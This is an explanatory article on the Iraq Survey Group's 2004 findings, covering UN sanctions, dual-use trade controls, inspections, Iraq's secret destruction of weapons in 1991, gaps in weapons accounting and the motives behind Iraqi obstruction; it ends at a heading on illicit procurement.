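# The Iraq Survey Group's findings on whether sanctions and dual-use controls stopped Iraq from rebuilding banned weapons

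## Iraq's obligations, the controls on dual-use goods and the Iraq Survey Group

The Iraq Survey Group (ISG) was an American, British and Australian body that investigated Iraq's nuclear, chemical, biological and missile programmes after the invasion of March 2003. The United States had argued for war largely on the charge that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, was keeping and making weapons that the United Nations had ordered him to give up in 1991. The ISG searched for them for more than a year. Its Comprehensive Report of 30 September 2004 is usually called the Duelfer report, after Charles Duelfer, the former UN weapons inspector who directed the later part of the search.

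The Iraq Survey Group (2004) reported that dozens of missions had found no significant stocks of banned weapons. Iraq had no stockpile of finished weapons or bulk agent ready for use, only a small number of old chemical munitions that its forces had abandoned. The group judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons stockpile by itself in 1991, and it saw no credible indication that production had resumed. Duelfer told a Senate committee on 6 October 2004 that Iraq had also eliminated its nuclear weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War (Kerr, *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*). According to RFE/RL's account of the same testimony, Iraq's last plant for making biological weapons was Al Hakam, which the UN destroyed in 1996.

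The Iraq Survey Group also concluded that Saddam wanted to get rid of the sanctions first and rebuild his weapons afterwards. It found that by 2001 smugglers were bringing prohibited goods, including 380 rocket engines, into Iraq with almost no trouble, and that Iraqi engineers were designing missiles on the assumption that such goods would keep coming. A reader could take the lack of banned weapons stockpiles as proof that the controls worked, or the smuggling as proof that they were about to fail. Deciding between these readings requires knowing what the controls were and what each could catch.

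### What Iraq had to give up

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the UN Security Council imposed a trade embargo under Resolution 661. A US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out in early 1991, and the Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to accept unconditionally the destruction, removal or "rendering harmless", under international supervision, of all its chemical and biological weapons, all stocks of agent, and all related research and manufacturing facilities. The same applied to ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. Iraq also had to hand over all nuclear material usable in weapons to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and give up the equipment and facilities for developing a bomb.

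The Council gave Iraq fifteen days to declare the locations, amounts and types of everything on the list. A new Special Commission (UNSCOM) would inspect the chemical, biological and missile sites that Iraq declared and any others that the commission chose, while the IAEA did the same for nuclear sites. Iraq also had to promise never to use, develop, build or acquire such items again, and the Council asked for plans to monitor its compliance from then on.

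The ban on buying Iraqi exports, which for Iraq meant oil, would lapse once the Council had approved a scheme to compensate Iraq's victims and agreed that Iraq had completed all the disarmament steps. Even then, the ban on selling Iraq arms, banned-weapon items and the technology and training behind them would stay until the Council decided otherwise.

Iraq's oil trade depended on a compliance finding, a judgement of whether Iraq was keeping its obligations. The UN Security Council, a political body, had to make that finding, so destroying the last banned weapons would not automatically end the sanctions. Duelfer wrote in the Iraq Survey Group's report that by 1996 it had become apparent that the United States could keep the Council from lifting them.

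### How the controls worked

Controls on trade mattered because Iraq had relied on foreign suppliers for its earlier arsenal. Between the mid-1970s and 1990, more than 200 of them provided major technology, equipment and materials for the chemical, biological and missile programmes, according to *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005) by UNMOVIC, the UN body that replaced UNSCOM. About 95 per cent of the precursors, the chemicals from which Iraq made its chemical agents, came from abroad. Many of the goods were dual-use, with civilian as well as weapons uses, so a ban on arms alone would have missed most of the trade. Some sellers did not know what Iraq wanted the goods for.

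A Security Council committee, named after Resolution 661, oversaw the embargo on Iraq. From the start of the ceasefire, exporters could send food to Iraq after notifying the committee, and other essential civilian supplies if no member objected. Trade grew substantially after the Oil-for-Food programme began in 1996. Iraq sold oil, the buyers paid into a UN-controlled account, and the UN used the money to pay for approved civilian goods.

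Each contract needed clearance, and any member of the Council could delay one indefinitely, according to MEED's *UN simplifies Iraqi sanctions regime*. UN News reported that contracts worth about $3.7 billion were on hold at one point. One week's new holds covered diesel locomotives, FM radio transmitters, water pumps, generators and laboratory equipment. Members usually said that the exporter had left out the technical specifications or that the goods might have a military use. Water pumps were hard to judge, for example, because both cities and chemical plants need them.

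In May 2002 the Council reversed the presumption. Under the procedure set out in the United Nations' *Security Council Approves List of Revised Sanctions on Iraq* (2002), the exporter's government sent each contract to the UN office that ran Oil-for-Food, which had ten working days to register it. Experts from UNMOVIC and the IAEA then had ten working days to check the contract for military goods and for items on a new Goods Review List, a 332-page catalogue of dual-use goods. They had to refuse military goods. They passed listed items to the 661 Committee, which had another ten working days to approve the item, attach conditions, refuse it or ask for more information. If the experts or the committee did not respond by their deadline, the sale went ahead. The sale of unlisted goods in the same contract could go ahead in any case.

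The committee's annual report (UN Security Council, 2003) described the change as easing humanitarian supply while strengthening control over dual-use items. Syria's ambassador voted for the resolution but complained that members had been blocking contracts, worth more than $5 billion by his figure, for political reasons.

However strictly the experts reviewed contracts, they could examine only those that exporters sent them. Suppliers who took cash and shipped goods through a neighbouring country never filled in the form, and Iraq had growing illicit revenue to pay them.

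**Inspection and monitoring inside Iraq.** UNSCOM and the IAEA had to find and destroy what was left of the old weapons programmes, and to monitor civilian industry so that Iraq did not start new ones. The Council approved the plans for long-term monitoring in Resolution 715 in October 1991, and they were to run until the Council ended them. Saddam at first refused them outright as a permanent invasion of Iraq's sovereignty. Monitoring was the only control that could track how equipment was used after delivery, because a committee in New York could not tell from a fermenter's specification what it would be used for two years later.

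Resolution 1051, adopted in March 1996, linked trade controls to inspections by requiring Iraq and the supplier's government to report separately each shipment of listed dual-use goods before it left for Iraq. Each notice had to name the supplier and the end user, describe the goods and give the expected date of dispatch. A joint unit of UNSCOM and the IAEA in New York collected the notices and compared them with what inspectors saw and what Iraq declared. Inspectors at a monitoring centre in Baghdad could then check in person, for example when a supplier's government had reported a delivery that Iraq had not.

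The mechanism was an information system with no power to license or forbid trade, as Council members repeatedly said in the debate recorded in the United Nations' *Security Council Approves Export/Import Monitoring Mechanism* (1996). While the embargo lasted, the 661 Committee still decided what Iraq could buy. The Council designed the notices for the period after sanctions, when Iraq would trade freely. Germany's ambassador expected the mechanism to have its full effect only then, and he called it a condition for lifting sanctions. Iraq never reached that stage under the mechanism, so the ISG's evidence about it covers only the years when it overlapped with the embargo.

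The import notification system worked while inspectors were in Iraq. UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq tried to use any of its declared imports for banned purposes between 1996 and 1998. Inspectors did notice several purchases of listed goods outside the system. Iraq said these came from the "local market", meaning private Iraqi traders who bought abroad. After the inspectors left, suppliers' governments kept sending notices, but Iraq sent none until it handed over the backlog in October 2002. For almost four years, the UN could not check suppliers' notices against Iraq's and had no inspectors in Baghdad to follow them up. UNMOVIC concluded that export licensing, notification and on-site verification give enough confidence only in combination.

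### Inspectors in and out of Iraq, 1991–2003

UNSCOM worked in Iraq from May 1991 to December 1998. In the first weeks, inspectors caught Iraq concealing weapons capabilities. The Security Council passed a resolution that August demanding more access, but nobody restarted the war over the concealment. According to the Iraq Survey Group, this taught Saddam roughly how much defiance would be tolerated. That same summer, he decided to get rid of his weapons, while keeping some production capacity that could pass as civilian and admitting nothing about biological weapons.

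For the next seven years Iraq mixed cooperation with obstruction. In the summer of 1995 it admitted to part of its biological programme. A few weeks later Husayn Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law, who had managed all the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and Iraq had to concede that it had withheld much more. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* records that inspectors supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in May and June 1996, and that in June Iraq refused them entry to sites they suspected were involved in hiding banned items.

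The arrangement broke down in 1998. That summer UNSCOM presented evidence that Iraq had filled missile warheads with the nerve agent VX, contrary to its declarations. Iraq ended full cooperation in August. In December the inspectors left just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and UNSCOM never returned. Iraqi officials said that if they had to live under sanctions, they preferred to do so without inspections.

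A year later the Council created UNMOVIC and said it might suspend sanctions if Iraq let UNMOVIC in. Iraq ignored the offer for nearly three years. During that time the IAEA still made a yearly visit to check Iraq's declared uranium, most recently in January 2002. Otherwise, outside governments relied on satellites, defectors and intercepted communications. In November 2002, as an invasion force assembled around Iraq, inspections resumed under UNMOVIC and the IAEA, with a tougher resolution behind them. They continued until March 2003, when the war began.

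### What American intelligence expected to find

In October 2002, a month before the inspectors returned, the US intelligence agencies issued a joint judgement on Iraq's weapons, a document of the kind that Washington calls a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). In the published key judgements of the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), the agencies made these claims:

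- Most agencies thought that Iraq was reconstituting its nuclear programme, that is, rebuilding a programme that had ended, and would probably have a weapon within the decade. Without fissile material from abroad they put the date at 2007 to 2009.
- Iraq had biological weapons, and every key part of its biological programme was active. It also had mobile plants which within three to six months could probably make as much agent as Iraq had produced in all the years before the Gulf War.
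- Iraq had begun making mustard gas and nerve agents again, and probably held between 100 and 500 tonnes of chemical agent, much of it added in the last year.
- Iraq was developing a drone that was probably meant to deliver biological agent.
- Iraq had missiles that flew beyond the 150-kilometre limit, and perhaps a few dozen hidden Scud-type missiles as well.

The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, seeing no compelling case that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The Air Force's intelligence director also dissented, because he thought the drones were mainly for reconnaissance. The agencies estimated Iraq's chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 tonnes, a range that did not come from measurement, and admitted in the same sentence that they had little specific information about the stockpile.

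President Bush later appointed the WMD Commission to explain the estimate. Its *Case Study* of Iraq compared the agencies' claims about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and drones with the ISG's findings, and called the claims "all wrong". The commission thought the agencies were right that Iraq had deployed missiles with a longer range than allowed, but about almost nothing else. It blamed the errors on thin intelligence collection and poor analysis, and found no evidence of political pressure on the analysts.

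### The Iraq Survey Group at work

In September 2002 the Pentagon asked former UNSCOM inspectors how to search for hidden weapons, and they recommended an investigation that would draw on help from Iraqis. War planners instead sent a military unit, the 75th Expeditionary Task Force, to search suspect sites one after another behind the advancing troops, as Duelfer recounted in *Finding the Truth*, an article for the CIA's in-house journal. The unit was looking for weapons that might kill soldiers and was not assigned to preserve the records and equipment that might show what had become of the weapons. Much of that evidence disappeared in the weeks after Baghdad fell.

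The Defense Department and the CIA's director, George Tenet, set up the ISG in May 2003 to conduct a more thorough search for banned weapons. Major General Keith Dayton commanded its staff of some 1,600, including support workers and contractors. Tenet chose David Kay, who had led nuclear inspections in Iraq in 1991, to direct the investigation. The ISG's teams started from a pre-war list of more than 500 suspect sites. They visited many of these, found no stockpiles, and then began to reconstruct what had happened.

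The Iraq Survey Group drew on laboratory tests, documents and interviews. A British and an American laboratory tested suspicious materials. A document centre in Qatar with more than 900 staff scanned about 36 million pages of Iraqi records, and linguists summarised the roughly one-third that looked directly relevant. The best evidence came from interviews with hundreds of Iraqis, including the senior officials whom the coalition held at Camp Cropper, a prison at Baghdad airport. Some of these officials wrote long answers to written questions about the regime's strategy. American troops captured Saddam in December 2003, and he talked for months to a single FBI agent with a background in murder cases.

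Kay concluded that there was no stockpile and left Iraq in December 2003. Tenet appointed Duelfer in January 2004, and Duelfer changed the question to why Saddam had at various times built, used, hidden and destroyed banned weapons, and what he would have done next. A new team worked on the regime's intentions. Other analysts went through the oil ministry's books to see how Saddam spent scarce money, and the group plotted the regime's decisions on a timeline fifteen feet long. Duelfer complained that some analysts, given free access to the country, kept going back to testing the pre-war estimates line by line.

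### The limits the group admitted

The Iraq Survey Group (ISG) acknowledged that in most respects it could gather less information than the UN inspectors had, even though it had the support of an occupying army. The coalition did not have enough troops to guard suspect sites, and looters stripped them. Investigators found a concrete slab at many places where a plant or laboratory had stood. From about November 2003, the insurgency made even short drives dangerous. Two soldiers died in April 2004 while protecting an ISG inspection, and a suicide car bomb killed two more later that year.

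Staff turnover also hurt the group's work. Analysts typically came for a couple of months and left as they were starting to understand their subject, so each newcomer asked detainees the same questions again. Only the chaplain stayed from the group's creation to the drafting of the report. At any one time, perhaps fifteen to twenty staff members were experts on Iraq's weapons.

Witnesses had reasons to distort the truth or avoid the ISG altogether. Iraqis who cooperated risked revenge from Saddam's supporters, and those who had worked on the programmes risked arrest. Detainees at Camp Cropper mixed freely, told each other what the interrogators were asking, and tended to blame people who were dead. Even an honest witness might know little, since many very senior Iraqis had not known before the war whether their country had such weapons. Former UN inspectors on the staff gave some protection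 against false testimony, because people find it harder to deceive someone who has questioned them for ten years. Captured documents also helped, as when investigators showed Vice President Taha Yasin Ramadan a document about his part in allocating oil contracts and he began to talk about the corruption.

These weaknesses affect some of the ISG's findings more than others. The looting of sites clearly weakens the ISG's failure to find weapons as evidence that none existed. But hundreds of people were in a position to know about a hidden arsenal. Some were in custody and wanted to be released, and others were free to sell what they knew. Iraqis did offer tips for money, but nearly all the tips were worthless or scams. In a note of March 2005, Duelfer wrote that someone would probably have given a concrete sign of any surviving capability. He expected any surprise to involve biological weapons,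 which need only small facilities. He also left open whether Iraq had moved materials abroad before the war, because the violence had stopped that inquiry.

### Whose judgement it was

Duelfer stated at the front of the report that it was his own independent judgement and "not an Intelligence Community product". The NIE was such a product, and many agencies contributed to it, bargained over the wording and recorded their dissents. Hundreds of people helped Duelfer, but he chose the methods, which he described as untypical of intelligence work, and settled the disputed interpretations himself. He wrote that the agencies were curious about where they had gone wrong and did not try to steer him. Tenet's only instruction was to find the truth.

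The advantage of this arrangement was that the bodies that had made the mistaken estimate did not have to approve the account of what was really there. But it relied heavily on the judgment of Duelfer, who had been UNSCOM's deputy chairman and had known many of the Iraqi officials for over a decade. To address this, he pressed for an unclassified report, over objections from the State Department and others, so that readers who disagreed with his interpretation could form their own.

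### Four separate questions

Anyone who does so has to keep apart four questions which the public argument over Iraq usually rolled into one.

- **Weapons:** did Iraq have finished weapons or bulk agent in 2003?
- **Programmes:** were Iraqis at work on developing or making them?
- **Latent capability:** did Iraq have people, plants and materials that it could have turned to weapons production, and how quickly?
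- **Intention:** what did Saddam mean to do once the sanctions were gone?

A country can have some of the four (weapons, programmes, capability and intention) without the others. A state with a modern chemical industry and no wish for nerve gas has the capability without the intention. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Iraq in 2003 had the intention and some of the capability, but neither the weapons nor the programmes. The evidence for each also differs. Investigators can dig up a shell or test a residue, and they can trace a production programme through invoices, payrolls and purchase orders. Capability is partly a matter of engineering judgement, and an estimate of it is of little use unless it includes how many months conversion to weapons production would take.

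Intention is the hardest of the four to establish. The Iraq Survey Group found no written plan for reviving the weapons and no group of officials assigned to make one. It inferred the plan from Saddam's few remarks and from what his lieutenants believed he wanted. Duelfer argued that investigators should not expect documents from a regime in which subordinates survived by guessing the leader's wishes, so the absence of documents was not evidence for or against a plan. He may well have been right about how Saddam ruled, but his argument also means that missing documents cannot count against his theory, which then rests largely on the statements of prisoners who were worried about prosecution.

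## The weapons Iraq destroyed in secret in 1991

Iraq began by trying to keep part of its arsenal. In April 1991, in the week after the Security Council passed Resolution 687, the heads of the missile, chemical, nuclear and biological programmes met under Amir al-Sa'adi, a senior deputy at the Military Industrialization Commission (MIC), the state body that ran weapons development. They brought inventories and their views on what to declare. The options they wrote down ranged from disclosing everything to hiding everything and claiming that coalition bombing had already destroyed it. Husayn Kamil, who managed all the programmes, combined parts of several options. According to the Iraq Survey Group's *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004), Iraq then declared some of its missiles and chemical weapons but said nothing about its biological and nuclear weapons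 programmes. It had made 75 "special" warheads for its Al Husayn missile, 50 chemical and 25 biological, and declared 30 of them.

Most officials expected the inspectors to stay only a couple of months, so hiding weapons did not look very risky. They later gave the ISG different reasons for hiding them. Tariq Aziz, the former deputy prime minister, said Kamil wanted the weapons for future use. Others cited fear of Iran or a wish to deter the Americans, who still had forces in Kuwait and southern Iraq.

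Iraq hid the biological warheads in a canal embankment northwest of Baghdad and a disused railway tunnel northeast of it. Soldiers buried the biological bombs at an airfield in western Iraq and at Al Aziziyah, a firing range southeast of the capital. In June 1991, American intelligence received reliable reports of hidden biological weapons at several sites, three of which Iraq named four years later, according to Health.mil's *Intelligence Related to Possible Sources of Biological Agent Exposure*, a CIA account of what troops in the Gulf War might have encountered. A report from August still placed the weapons underground. By then Iraqis had probably blown up most of them, apparently without American intelligence detecting it.

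### The order to destroy

In late June 1991 David Kay led an IAEA team to two sites where Iraq was keeping undeclared equipment for enriching uranium. Guards refused to let the inspectors in and fired warning shots over their heads, but the team photographed and filmed the equipment. The regime's leaders feared that the United States would restart the war. Amir Rashid, another MIC deputy, telephoned Mahmud Bilal, a former deputy head of the chemical programme, and ordered him to destroy all the hidden chemical and biological munitions within 48 hours. When Bilal said this was impossible, Rashid told him to use the air force and the missile troops.

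Bilal gathered colleagues from Al Muthanna, the main chemical weapons plant, and they visited the hiding places. At Al Aziziyah they poured disinfectant into the biological bombs, rolled them into a pit and set off explosives. They used too little explosive, so some bombs survived intact. They also forgot ten tonnes of a mustard gas precursor in the city of Samarra, remembered it a month later and burned it.

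Officials disagreed about the date of the decision. Husam Amin, who later headed the Iraqi office that dealt with inspectors, said Kamil had decided in April to destroy the biological weapons. Rihab Taha, a senior scientist in the biological programme, recalled a spoken order in early May. The Iraq Survey Group could not tell whether Kamil had at first meant to keep the weapons and clean up only the laboratories and plants. Iraq told UNMOVIC (2003) that the clean-up of the biological sites lasted from June to August and ended before the first biological inspectors arrived.

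If Iraq had given the hidden weapons to UNSCOM, as Resolution 687 required, it would have had to admit that its April declaration was false and reveal a biological programme it had not declared at all. Saddam wanted sanctions lifted, and Duelfer, writing for the Iraq Survey Group, called the destruction a "tactical retreat" to that end. Destroying the weapons in secret avoided these admissions, but it left Iraq with no outside witnesses and few records to support its story later. In March 1992 Iraq told UNSCOM that it had destroyed some missiles and chemical munitions. It kept hiding the destruction of its biological weapons because it had never admitted to having any.

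### Husayn Kamil's defection

Iraq tried to trade information about its biological weapons program for relief from sanctions. In the spring of 1995, Aziz told Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's chairman, that Iraq would "satisfy" him on biological weapons if his June report to the Security Council was positive about missiles and chemical weapons. The report was positive enough for Aziz to make a partial admission. Saddam then threatened to end all cooperation unless the Council lifted the oil embargo.

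Kamil fled to Jordan a few weeks later, and the plan failed. Nobody in Baghdad knew what he would tell the inspectors, so Saddam decided to hand over almost everything important that Iraq was still hiding. The material included twelve trunks of documents on chemical weapons, with evidence of more research on the nerve agent VX than Iraq had admitted. Iraq blamed Kamil for hiding the papers. He had ordered officials to collect them in 1991, but officers of the Special Republican Guard, a force that protected the regime, had kept them in Baghdad safe houses and on a farm.

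Iraq also admitted that it had filled bombs and warheads with biological agents, and that it had hidden Scud-type missiles after the war to help it rebuild its missile force. It said it had destroyed all of these in 1991. The Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent* recounts that UN inspectors could not verify the claim about the missiles, became warier of Iraqi admissions, and began more intrusive inspections. From the inspectors' side this was sensible, because Iraq had just spent four years denying that the weapons existed.

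A letter from that month supports Iraq's story better than anything Iraq told the UN. Shortly after Kamil fled, Husam Amin wrote to Saddam's son Qusay, listing the secrets Kamil might reveal. They included the filling of biological weapons, agent production at a vaccine plant and an undeclared missile project. Amin also wrote that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in the summer of 1991, not in the autumn of 1990 as it had told the UN. He mentioned no existing weapons or missiles. A hidden arsenal would have been the most damaging secret of all, and he had no reason to deceive Qusay by leaving it out. Amin later acknowledged writing the letter, and the Iraq Survey Group judged it authentic. The UN inspectors did not have it when they were deciding how far to trust Iraq.

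### How inspectors built a material balance

Inspectors calculated a material balance for each type of weapon or material. They started with the quantity Iraq had made or imported, then subtracted what it had used, what the 1991 war had destroyed, what inspectors had destroyed and what Iraq had destroyed alone. The remainder should still have been in Iraq. The result was only as reliable as the least reliable figure in the calculation. Inspectors had counted the warheads UNSCOM destroyed, but for those Iraq destroyed alone in 1991 they had only Iraqi statements, a few documents and whatever remains they could excavate.

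Iraq declared that it had destroyed 29,662 chemical munitions on its own, all but 854 of them unfilled, according to UNSCOM figures reproduced by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. It said another 41,998 were lost in the Gulf War. UNSCOM accepted about 34,000 of those losses, but the bombing had damaged the storage sites too badly for an exact count. UNSCOM could not account for some 16,000 unfilled munitions and 550 mustard gas shells. The Iraq Inquiry, the British public inquiry into the 2003 war, attributed this mainly to Iraq's unilateral destruction of weapons. There was also a discrepancy of about 4,000 tonnes in the main precursors.

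The R-400, an aircraft bomb that held about 100 litres of liquid, is an example of how such a balance fails. Iraq declared that it had filled 157 of these bombs with biological agents: 100 with botulinum toxin, 50 with anthrax and 7 with aflatoxin, a poison from mould. It said it had destroyed all 157 at Al Aziziyah.

UNSCOM's excavations at the range accounted for 24 R-400 bombs. In February 1997 its team found three intact bombs, all of which tested positive for botulinum toxin or the bacterium that makes it. One lacked the black stripe that was supposed to mark bombs for anthrax or botulinum toxin, and the inspectors had expected it to contain aflatoxin, so the markings were unreliable. Because Iraq had kept using the range to destroy other munitions, the team concluded that it could not determine how many R-400s had gone into the pits.

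Iraq started digging again on 19 February 2003, a month before the war, and invited UNMOVIC to watch, according to a UN statement published by the IAEA. The diggers found evidence of 104 more bombs, and UNMOVIC (2003) identified anthrax DNA in liquid from two of them. UNMOVIC therefore accepted 128 bombs in total as accounted for. Within weeks, the digging had reduced the number of missing bombs from 133 to 29, although Iraq's arsenal had not changed.

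Bilal told the Iraq Survey Group (ISG) that the true number at Al Aziziyah was 133 or 134, not the 157 Iraq had declared. He said the 157 came from the diary of an officer at the range, who had got it wrong. The ISG tried to check his account against the 200 casings that Iraq said it had made for biological use.

| Account | Filled bombs destroyed at Al Aziziyah | Empty casings destroyed at Al Muthanna | Defective casings thrown in a river | Total |
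|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, to UNSCOM in the late 1990s | 157 | 37 | 6 | 200 |
| Bilal, to the Iraq Survey Group | 133–134 | 60–61 | 6 | 199–201 |
| UN inspectors' figures | 128 | 58 | 6 | 192 |

Iraq's old account and Bilal's new one contradict each other, yet both come to about 200 bombs. Bilal's has fewer filled bombs and reaches that total only by counting more empty ones. He based the higher number of empty bombs on a video of UNSCOM destroying casings in 1991, but only 30 of the casings in it had the black stripe. He believed the rest were also for biological weapons, although Iraq used the same type of bomb for chemical agents. If they were chemical casings, Bilal's total falls well short of 200. Both the 200 and the 157 came from Iraq, and UNSCOM, UNMOVIC and the Iraqis all regarded the 157 as a soft estimate.

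Inspectors accounted for all or nearly all of Iraq's special missile warheads. They supervised the destruction of the 30 that Iraq declared in 1991, and between 1992 and 1998 UNSCOM recovered the remains of 43 to 45 of the other 45. Iraq's account of what the warheads had contained was less consistent. It had declared five with anthrax and sixteen with botulinum toxin, but UNSCOM then found traces of anthrax from seven. A senior Iraqi official responded by swapping the numbers, to sixteen with anthrax and five with botulinum toxin. According to the Iraq Inquiry, UNSCOM objected that this contradicted everything that the men who had filled and destroyed the warheads had said for three years. Bilal eventually explained that nobody knew how many warheads had held each agent, because nobody had kept records of the filling.

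### VX and the air force document

The chemical dispute that did most to end cooperation in 1998 was also about warheads. The Iraq Survey Group dated the discovery of VX traces on warhead fragments to April 1997. Iraq maintained it had made VX only on a pilot scale, destroyed it in 1991 and never put it into a weapon.

In July 1998 UNSCOM also found an air force record of the chemical bombs Iraq had dropped between 1983 and 1988, during the war with Iran. Iraq refused to hand it over. The two disputes angered the Iraqi leadership and helped to persuade Saddam to suspend cooperation with the inspectors. When UNMOVIC later got a copy, it listed 13,000 bombs, 6,500 fewer than the 19,500 Iraq had claimed to have used. UNMOVIC, as quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, said that without evidence to the contrary it "must assume these quantities are now unaccounted for".

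The ISG later found that Iraq had lied to the UN about VX. Iraq had said that three bombs it filled with the agent in 1988 were part of a storage trial, but it had dropped them on Iran, so they were long gone by 2003. The traces on the warheads remain unexplained, because according to the ISG the 50 chemical warheads held the nerve agent sarin or ingredients for mixing nerve agent, and none held VX.

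### What an accounting gap could show

Inspectors found fewer bomb remains at Al Aziziyah than Iraq's declaration implied, but this does little to show whether Iraq had secretly kept two dozen biological bombs. The same shortfall would have appeared if Iraq had kept none and an officer had written the wrong number in his diary. To show that a weapon still existed, inspectors needed evidence that an honest error would not produce, such as a recent delivery order, a guarded store or a witness who had seen the bomb after 1991.

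A large gap in a country's weapons records is not necessarily stronger evidence of hidden weapons than a small one. A country that has fired tens of thousands of chemical munitions in a war, lost more to bombing and hurriedly destroyed the rest will have large discrepancies in its records. Even a nearly complete account left doubt. UNSCOM concluded that it had effectively accounted for 817 of the 819 Scud missiles Iraq had imported. UNMOVIC still said it could not rule out that Iraq had kept some, according to the Arms Control Association.

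The inspectors nevertheless had good reasons to pursue the gaps. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) cites the Security Council instruction that required the commission to "address unresolved disarmament issues". Iraq had also hidden weapons behind false declarations in 1991. Twenty-nine R-400 bombs could carry about 2,900 litres of agent, and a cautious inspector could not dismiss them as a clerical error on the word of the officials who had denied for four years that the bombs existed.

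Shortly before the war, UNMOVIC found a few empty chemical rocket warheads in a bunker southwest of Baghdad, which kept alive the doubts about Iraq's account. The bunker was fairly new, so someone had moved them there within the past few years. Iraq said that it had overlooked them in 1991. UNMOVIC allowed that this might be true, but warned that the warheads "could also be the tip of a submerged iceberg", in a passage quoted by the Iraq Inquiry. Between the invasion and 2011, American troops found almost 5,000 chemical munitions, all from the 1980s. Some of the munitions that Iraq had not accounted for therefore did exist, but they were leftovers and not the new arsenal that the NIE had described.

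Iraq made its own position worse. In late 2002, weeks before UNMOVIC arrived, officials reportedly ordered employees of Amin's office to collect every document that showed a discrepancy between the munitions Iraq had made and those it had used or destroyed. The papers filled sixteen boxes and went to the intelligence service to be hidden or disposed of. The discrepancies apparently came from bad bookkeeping, but an inspector who had heard about the boxes would have assumed that Iraq was hiding weapons.

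### Why Iraqi officials went on obstructing

In *Cheater's Dilemma*, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2020) explains Iraq's behaviour by the choice it faced after cheating. Each new revelation showed that an earlier declaration had been false and made the Council unlikely to lift sanctions, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. Iraq could not count on a reward even for a complete confession, because the United States could block any relief, and Saddam had seen the concessions of 1995 lead to more inspections.

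She adds what economists call a principal-agent problem: a leader cannot see everything his subordinates do, and they have interests of their own. The Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, an announcement of a seminar she gave, notes that officials still acted as if they had something to hide after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995. They also disagreed among themselves about what to disclose.

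In 1991 Taha's staff took some of the anthrax stock to a bungalow at Radwaniyah, near one of Saddam's main palaces and surrounded by Special Republican Guard barracks. They later neutralised it and dumped it there. According to the Iraq Survey Group's *Bulk BW Agents*, they never told the UN because they were afraid of telling the regime where they had poured the anthrax. They also thought that a new story would cause trouble with the UN without improving the material balance. Taha still kept quiet in 2003, and her silence strengthened the suspicion that Iraq had biological weapons, The Washington Times (2005) reported.

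In October 2002 the minister in charge of the MIC made other scientists personally responsible for any prohibited item that the UN found. Vice President Ramadan threatened more than 400 of them with dire consequences if inspectors discovered anything that delayed the end of sanctions. These threats were meant to secure compliance, but they gave every scientist a motive to get rid of questionable papers and equipment before anyone could ask about them, and to an outsider that looks like a cover-up.

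Gregory Koblentz, another political scientist, argues that Iraq obstructed UNSCOM in the late 1990s mainly because Saddam feared for his own safety and wanted to protect the organisations that guarded him. Koblentz disputes the leading explanation, that Saddam wanted enemies such as Iran to stay unsure whether he had weapons. The inspectors had reasoned that only Saddam could have ordered the concealment, so they investigated the presidential office, the Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard, which also protected him from coups and assassins. Duelfer wrote in the Iraq Survey Group's report that this conflict was "obvious and unavoidable" if both sides pursued their aims to the full. Saddam's fear had some basis, since the United States had gathered intelligence on Iraq through UNSCOM, as American officials acknowledged in January 1999.

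Koblentz's argument accounts well for the blocked entrances at palaces and guard barracks, where the orders probably did come from the top. It doesn't explain why Taha kept her secret about the anthrax or why officials packed up sixteen boxes of embarrassing figures, which Braut-Hegghammer's argument fits better. The two arguments are compatible, and under either one Iraq could have obstructed inspectors for years without having any weapons to hide. The inspectors still had reason to pursue the Special Republican Guard, because its officers had been hiding weapons documents until 1995. The CIA later reviewed how it had misread Iraq's behaviour.

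### What the Iraq Survey Group could confirm

The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq had destroyed almost all of its undeclared chemical and biological weapons in 1991, along with its long-range missiles. It had "important reservations" about this finding for the biological weapons and missiles. Violence prevented its teams from digging up and counting fragments, and many of the officials they interviewed had lied to UNSCOM before. The group relied heavily on Bilal for its findings on the chemical and biological munitions, and it called this a weakness in its analysis. However, UN excavations before the war had confirmed parts of his account. At one site they accounted for roughly the 157 tonnes of a VX precursor that he said his men had mixed into the soil. That evidence and Amin's 1995 letter both predate the invasion, so neither man could have arranged them afterwards to please his questioners.

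Officials still disagreed about the 550 mustard shells. Most repeated the earlier account that the shells had burned by accident near Karbala. The former head of the MIC said the Special Republican Guard still had all 550 south of Baghdad in early 2003. The ISG could not establish what had happened to the shells, and it noted that their contents would still be highly toxic.

The group knew least about bulk biological agent, the liquid that Iraq had never put into weapons. It could not draw up a material balance because it did not know how much agent Iraq had made, how much it had put into weapons, how many weapons held each agent or how much bulk agent it had destroyed. Accounts of the destruction conflicted. Iraq had told the UN that it destroyed certain tanks of botulinum toxin in July 1991, but one official said that a truck had carried them around Baghdad until September or October. A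 participant remembered destroying three tanks of anthrax at Al Aziziyah, but the range's log book listed two. Bilal said that parts of the third had turned up in 2003, but nobody else confirmed this. Taha said that in early 1992 she had used household disinfectant and a steriliser to destroy the vials of bacteria from which new agent could be grown, but the group could not verify this.

A former member of the programme told investigators that Iraq had made far more anthrax than it admitted, using about 550 kilograms of growth medium that it had declared lost. From this and other information, the Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had probably left thousands of litres of anthrax out of its declarations. The group questioned other people who should have known about it but learned nothing more. It found no evidence that Iraq had kept any of this anthrax or destroyed all of it, but thought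 there was only a very small chance that any had lasted until 2003.

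## Illicit money, the procurement network and the missile parts it bought

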